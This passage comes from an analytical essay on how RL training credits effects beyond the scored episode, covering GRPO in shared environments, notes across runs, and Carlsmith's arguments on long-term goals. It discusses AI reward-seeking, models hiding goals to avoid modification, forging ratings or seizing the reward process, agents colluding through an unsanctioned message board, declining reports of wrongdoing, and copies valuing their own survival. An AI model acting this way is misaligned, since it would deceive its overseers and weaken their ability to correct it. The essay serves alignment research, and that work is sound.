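The expectation is the policy gradient for a reward of F(y), and dividing by J changes only the step size. The first update on fresh samples therefore has the same average direction as a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for responses that pass and 0 for the rest.

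In the earlier multiplication example, the model gets the right answer 80 per cent of the time when it starts with "First" and 30 per cent of the time when it starts with a number. Suppose it starts with "First" in 10 per cent of its responses, and the developers keep only the right answers. Of the remaining responses, 23 per cent start with "First". If the model learns to match these responses and the developers keep repeating the process, the share rises to 44 per cent, then 68, then 85. These figures assume that the two success rates stay the same.

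The filter also sets the scored window. If developers keep whole conversations that ended with a high rating and train on every reply in them, the first reply gets credit for its effect on the last one. If they keep conversations with users who returned the next day, the model's replies get credit for bringing those users back. Teacher forcing doesn't prevent this, because the model's own choices help determine which text it later trains on.

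The same could happen without deliberate filtering. People post the chatbot answers they like, and developers collect text from the web to train later models. Answers that people are more likely to share would then become more common in the training data.

### Runs that share an environment

GRPO compares each response with the average score of its group, which is safe only if the responses can't affect one another's scores. Agents that share a server or files can break this condition. The calculation below is based on the GRPO formula, not on experimental results.

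Suppose n runs share an environment, and an action in one of them raises that run's reward by a and lowers each of the other rewards by h. The group's average changes by (a − (n − 1)h)/n. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of the run that took the action therefore changes by

a − (a − (n − 1)h)/n = (a + h)(n − 1)/n

Lowering every other run's reward by some amount earns the same credit as raising one's own reward by that amount. For a group of eight coding agents on one server, some examples are:

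| Action | Effect on own reward | Effect on each other run | Credit with no baseline | Credit with a group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a job that slows the server | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| Repair a tool that everyone uses | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Leave a useful note for the others | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.18 |

With the group average, training favours slowing the server, even though this lowers every run's reward, and it discourages leaving the note. The changes in the other runs' advantages don't correct this, because they affect the updates for those runs' actions, where they cancel out on average, as inherited gifts did in the daily choice.

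Context swapping relies on a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues explain that a learner that cooperates raises the score of the next learner in that environment, which lowers its own ranking. This effect was useful to them because they wanted to discourage investment in the future. Designers who want agents to work together on a shared server would have to avoid it, for example by giving the whole group a single score or using a baseline from runs that don't share the server.

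The harm earns this credit only if the affected runs belong to the same group and the effect reaches them before they are scored. If the runs belong to different groups, only the action's effect on its own run counts. Separate sandboxes are meant to prevent one run from affecting another. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation group METR, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 of them in separate sandboxes. This happened in an evaluation, not in training.

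### Files and memory that outlast a run

A run can also affect later runs. Suppose a coding agent can leave notes in a folder that the next run will read. A run succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the previous run left a note and 40 per cent if it didn't. Writing a note doesn't help the run that writes it. If training scores each run separately and uses policy gradients on fresh samples, writing the note gets no credit, for the same reason that giving got no credit with same-day rewards.

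Filtering can change this if the data come from several versions of the model. Suppose version A writes notes in 90 per cent of its runs and version B in 10 per cent, and each has its own folder. Version A then succeeds 76 per cent of the time and version B 44 per cent. If both do the same number of runs, half of all runs contain note-writing, but 61 per cent of the successful runs do, so fine-tuning on the successful runs makes note-writing more common.

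No note helped the run that wrote it. The successful runs come mostly from version A, whose folder usually contained a note from the previous run. This is the same correlation between past and present actions that kept the Q-learning agents cooperating. The share would still rise, to 57 per cent, if writing a note lowered the writer's chance of success by ten percentage points. Keeping equal numbers of successful runs from each version removes the effect in the first case, where writing a note doesn't lower the writer's chance of success.

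Chatbot memory features similarly let information stored in one conversation affect a user's ratings in later ones. OpenAI says that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that they do so broadly. The results of an A/B test that runs for weeks would include such effects even if each training reward covered only one response.

Designers can include these effects on purpose by putting several attempts at a task in one episode, as *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) does with its agent, AdA. An agent with eight attempts might get more reward overall by using the first to explore, even if it got less reward on that attempt. AdA's scores on the first attempt were about the same whether the episode contained one attempt or eight. Its training counted the rewards from every attempt but discounted later ones, which may have discouraged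 giving up early reward to explore. Or such exploration may not have helped on these tasks anyway.

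## Effects that no update credits

A coding agent that gets no credit for leaving a useful note may still leave one. If an effect lies outside every scored window, training neither encourages nor discourages it, and its frequency depends on the behaviours that training reinforces for other reasons.

### Uncredited or discouraged

Suppose a company trains a support assistant on customers' ratings. For a common fault, the assistant can offer a quick workaround, which gets an average rating of 0.8, or a full repair, which takes longer and gets 0.7. After a workaround, 60 per cent of customers come back the next week. After a repair, 10 per cent do. The table shows the average policy-gradient push when the assistant chooses each option half the time:

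| What the updates count | Score for workaround | Score for repair | Push towards workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.025 |
| The rating, plus 0.5 for a return | 1.10 | 0.75 | +0.088 |
| The rating, minus 0.5 for a return | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.038 |

The push in the top row would be the same whether every customer came back or none did. Training favours the workaround because of its rating, so the share of customers who come back still rises from 35 per cent towards 60. Only the penalty in the bottom row discourages these returns.

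But a penalty also creates an incentive. The assistant could now gain by telling customers that nobody can help them any further. For a similar reason, Krueger and colleagues would often rather hide the incentive to change people's preferences than create one to preserve them. Suppose 20 per cent of customers would want a cheaper plan after reading a fair comparison. If the company subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a customer's preferences change, withholding the comparison raises the assistant's average reward by 0.2. It would gain nothing by doing so if preferences were left outside the window instead.

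Designers may also want an effect that they don't reward. Krueger and colleagues mention an alarm that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, it prevents the crashes it predicts, as its designers intend, and so changes its own data.

### A habit that training doesn't reward

When two behaviours score equally, the updates don't keep their frequencies fixed. Noise can shift them, as can small pressures from elsewhere, such as a time limit or an update to shared parameters.

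In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained up to nine copies of a 120-billion-parameter language model to work together as a small company, with one shared reward. They then put saved versions of the model through three invented scenarios where something was wrong and the agents could tell a human outside the group. The table shows how often the agents told a human as training went on. The first two rows count runs, and the last counts individual agents.

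| Scenario | Step 50 | Step 170 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Other agents plan a cyberattack | 77% | 3% or less | 0% |
| A manager wants a false safety report signed | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

The agents almost never took part in the wrongdoing, and until late in training they nearly always recognised it. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't isolate the cause.

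A behaviour that gets no credit gets no average push in either direction, so the missing reward explains the decline in reporting less well than it explains why nothing corrected it. Something else probably pushed reporting down. Training had a deadline, so time spent on anything but the task reduced reward, and a habit of dealing only with colleagues could have spread to the new scenarios. In the safety-report scenario, reporting climbed back to 68 per cent at step 190 before falling again, which doesn't look like one steady pressure.

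They also had the agents play cooperation games. Cooperation held up where it was enforced or benefited the agents within the episode, and declined where it depended on trust or brought no such benefit.

### Four routes to a regular effect

The returning customers are a *side effect of scored behaviour*. The workaround is rated on the time it saves, but it also leads customers to return. If the assistant learned an equally quick repair, fewer customers would return, with no loss of reward.

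A *correlation with a scored proxy* is harder to remove. If customers who grow fond of the assistant give higher ratings and also come back to chat, training favours whatever makes customers fond of the assistant. If the designers ban compliments, the updates can reinforce jokes or sympathy instead, and customers will keep coming back. The correlation can also break. If customers start giving high ratings just to end the conversation, for example, the updates will reinforce whatever makes them do that.

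An effect can also occur regularly because an overseer approves actions that they predict will cause it, as in MONA. If raters favour replies that they expect to keep customers, and they forecast well, more customers will stay.

Finally, the model may have *a learned goal that reaches past the episode*. An assistant trained only on ratings could learn the goal of having loyal customers, and then try to bring customers back whenever it saw a way. The other routes depend on what the assistant does to score well, whereas a learned goal can also lead to behaviour in use that never occurred in training.

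### Two sources of long-term goals

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model might acquire goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. In the first, the goal arises independently of any gaming of the training process. The model that collects gold coins might develop the goal of getting coins over all time before it knows that other episodes exist. It might later learn that it is in training and work out that a high score will protect this goal from being changed. The goal might also form after the model understands training. For example, an AI scientist might develop the goal of learning as much as it can about the universe.

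One reason to expect goals that outlast the episode is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes for a mathematics problem may still care whether the problem is solved in the sixth minute. Models may also measure time in steps or tokens instead of days. An assistant that learns to finish within 100 clicks could still take weeks if the user pauses between clicks. Carlsmith thinks this makes such goals more likely.

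The main reason to doubt that training gives a model a long-term goal is that updates weaken such a goal whenever it reduces reward in the episode. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a problem. If it spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it misses the reward for writing a solution itself.

Designers can set up such conflicts on purpose. They could offer the coin collector one coin now or ten after the episode, and score only the coins it has when the episode ends. A model whose goal is to collect coins over all time waits for the ten and scores 0, so the updates weaken that goal. This works reliably only while the model doesn't understand training. Once it does, it may take the single coin to avoid being changed, and the updates then reinforce hiding the goal.

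In Carlsmith's second story, training extends a goal's time horizon *because* the longer horizon leads the model to game its training. Suppose a model is curious only about the current episode, and its curiosity sometimes lowers its reward. If its curiosity had no time limit, it might decide to score as well as possible now so that it could explore later. Its score would rise, so training would favour removing the limit.

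Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to raise the score, and making the model curious about a slightly longer period probably wouldn't lead it to plan for life after training. Carlsmith compares this with trying to make someone who wants to spend time with his family devote himself to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He doesn't rule out that small steps could produce such a change, because intuitions about what they can achieve are unreliable. Some people, for example, wrongly thought that eyes couldn't evolve. Carlsmith also thinks it matters how long training episodes are and whether designers use short ones to teach a model to pursue long-term results.

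### Testing how far a goal reaches

The most direct recent experiment measures whether models care about the score, but not for how long. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades code prefers one style and users prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. They measured how much more often a copy uses a style when the grader, rather than users, prefers it.

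This gap grew over the course of training, while similar gaps between users, developers and a fictional EU law stayed small. In a late version, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In a check, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on its rewards had a gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

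A model could side with the grader because it wants a high score, or because a high score protects some later goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same project, says that the results fit both explanations but that the first is more likely for current models. To tell them apart, it proposes changing what a model believes about the grader's power. If a model behaves differently once it believes that graders can't affect its long-term goal, it was probably pleasing them for the sake of that goal.

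Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, had models choose between sooner and later rewards. Some reasoning models chose the later options when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A preference that a prompt can shift so easily is weak evidence of a goal acquired in training. Willingness to wait is also different from how far into the future a goal extends. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defines the time horizon separately, as the future moment at which an agent evaluates outcomes.

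In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) simulate a platform where each copy of a model pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The copy chooses between packages of tasks that earn credits for itself and for either another model or its own continuation. A copy that gives up credits for another model might value that model's survival or expect a favour in return. To distinguish these motives, Perrault and Wilder suggest varying whether the other model will learn of the choice. They found different mechanisms in different models, but a change in framing could dramatically alter a model's behaviour.

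None of these experiments tested Carlsmith's first story, which would require training the same model with short and long windows and then comparing how far its goals reached.

### Gains within one episode

A capable model may be able to gain a great deal even within a short window. Suppose the support assistant's only goal is a high rating for the current conversation. In training, it can forge the ratings of simulated customers, but developers read the transcripts and give forgeries a low score. The assistant may learn to leave ratings alone or to please whoever assigns the real score. If it learns the second lesson and later finds that it can forge the real score, it has a reason to do so even if it has no interest in what happens after the conversation.

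Carlsmith accepts that a model seeking reward only on the current episode will plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if that would bring it more reward. He is still more afraid of models that scheme to gain power later.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* replies by considering what the model can do before its reward arrives. It defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If an episode covers one small task, the model probably can't take control of anything important in time. A model without goals beyond the episode also has less reason to hide. Developers could honestly offer it control over its own training inside a sealed container, and in theory it would set its reward to the maximum, even if that meant never being released. If it earned a separate reward for monitoring another copy of itself, it would gain nothing by covering up for that copy.

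This reply is weaker if the model regards its whole deployment as one episode, because it then has far more time to take control. Zarov and colleagues already train on episodes of more than five hours, with several agents working at once. Copies in different episodes might also cooperate. The honest offer works only if the model believes it, and developers who train against bad results may just teach the model to distrust such offers.

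Another essay from Redwood Research raises the possibility that people or AI systems could reward today's actions much later, for instance by reinforcing them retroactively. Developers control the rewards they give, but they can't stop someone else from promising different ones. A model that took such promises seriously would have reason to act with the distant future in mind, even if it wanted only reward for its current action.

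The reply is therefore convincing for an assistant that writes one answer and is then scored, but much weaker for an agent that works for hours with access to the machines that compute its reward.

### Auditing a support assistant

Designers can audit a training set-up by looking for a path from each effect they care about to an update. Suppose a company trains a pretrained model as an assistant, using policy gradients on fresh samples. Each conversation is an episode, and the customer's rating at the end is the only reward. The assistant can save notes for later conversations, and the company publishes some conversations on its help pages.

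| Effect | Path to an update | What would open a path | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later tokens are easier to predict | In pretraining, none for the choice of words, but hidden states get credit for helping later predictions | Crediting the model's own tokens with the losses that follow | Stop-gradients on earlier hidden states |
| A good rating | The rating multiplies the update for every token the assistant wrote | Already open | Scoring a test of the repaired device instead |
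| The customer returns next week | None, because the rating comes first | Choosing between versions by how many customers return | Choosing without data on returns |
| A later run reads a note | None for the run that wrote it | One reward for several runs, or fine-tuning on successes pooled from different versions | Deleting notes after each run |
| The text enters a future training set | None in this training run | Training the next model on published conversations | Leaving those conversations out |

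In the policy-gradient stage, making later tokens easier earns credit only if it leads to a better rating.

Customer returns could accidentally influence which version of the assistant is chosen. Suppose one version offers workarounds 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. By the earlier figures, 55 per cent of the first version's customers would return, compared with 15 per cent of the second's. A manager who takes returns as a sign of loyalty would choose the first version, even though it fixes fewer devices. Keeping return rates out of the decision would prevent this, but customers would still come back after every failed workaround.

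Effects through published text take longer. If a model produces equal numbers of workaround and repair conversations, and the company publishes 40 per cent of the workarounds, because customers rate them highly, but only 20 per cent of the repairs, two-thirds of the conversations on its help pages will be workarounds. A later model trained on those pages learns to offer workarounds more often, even though no update to the present model took publication into account. The company can leave the pages out of its own training data, but other developers may still collect them.
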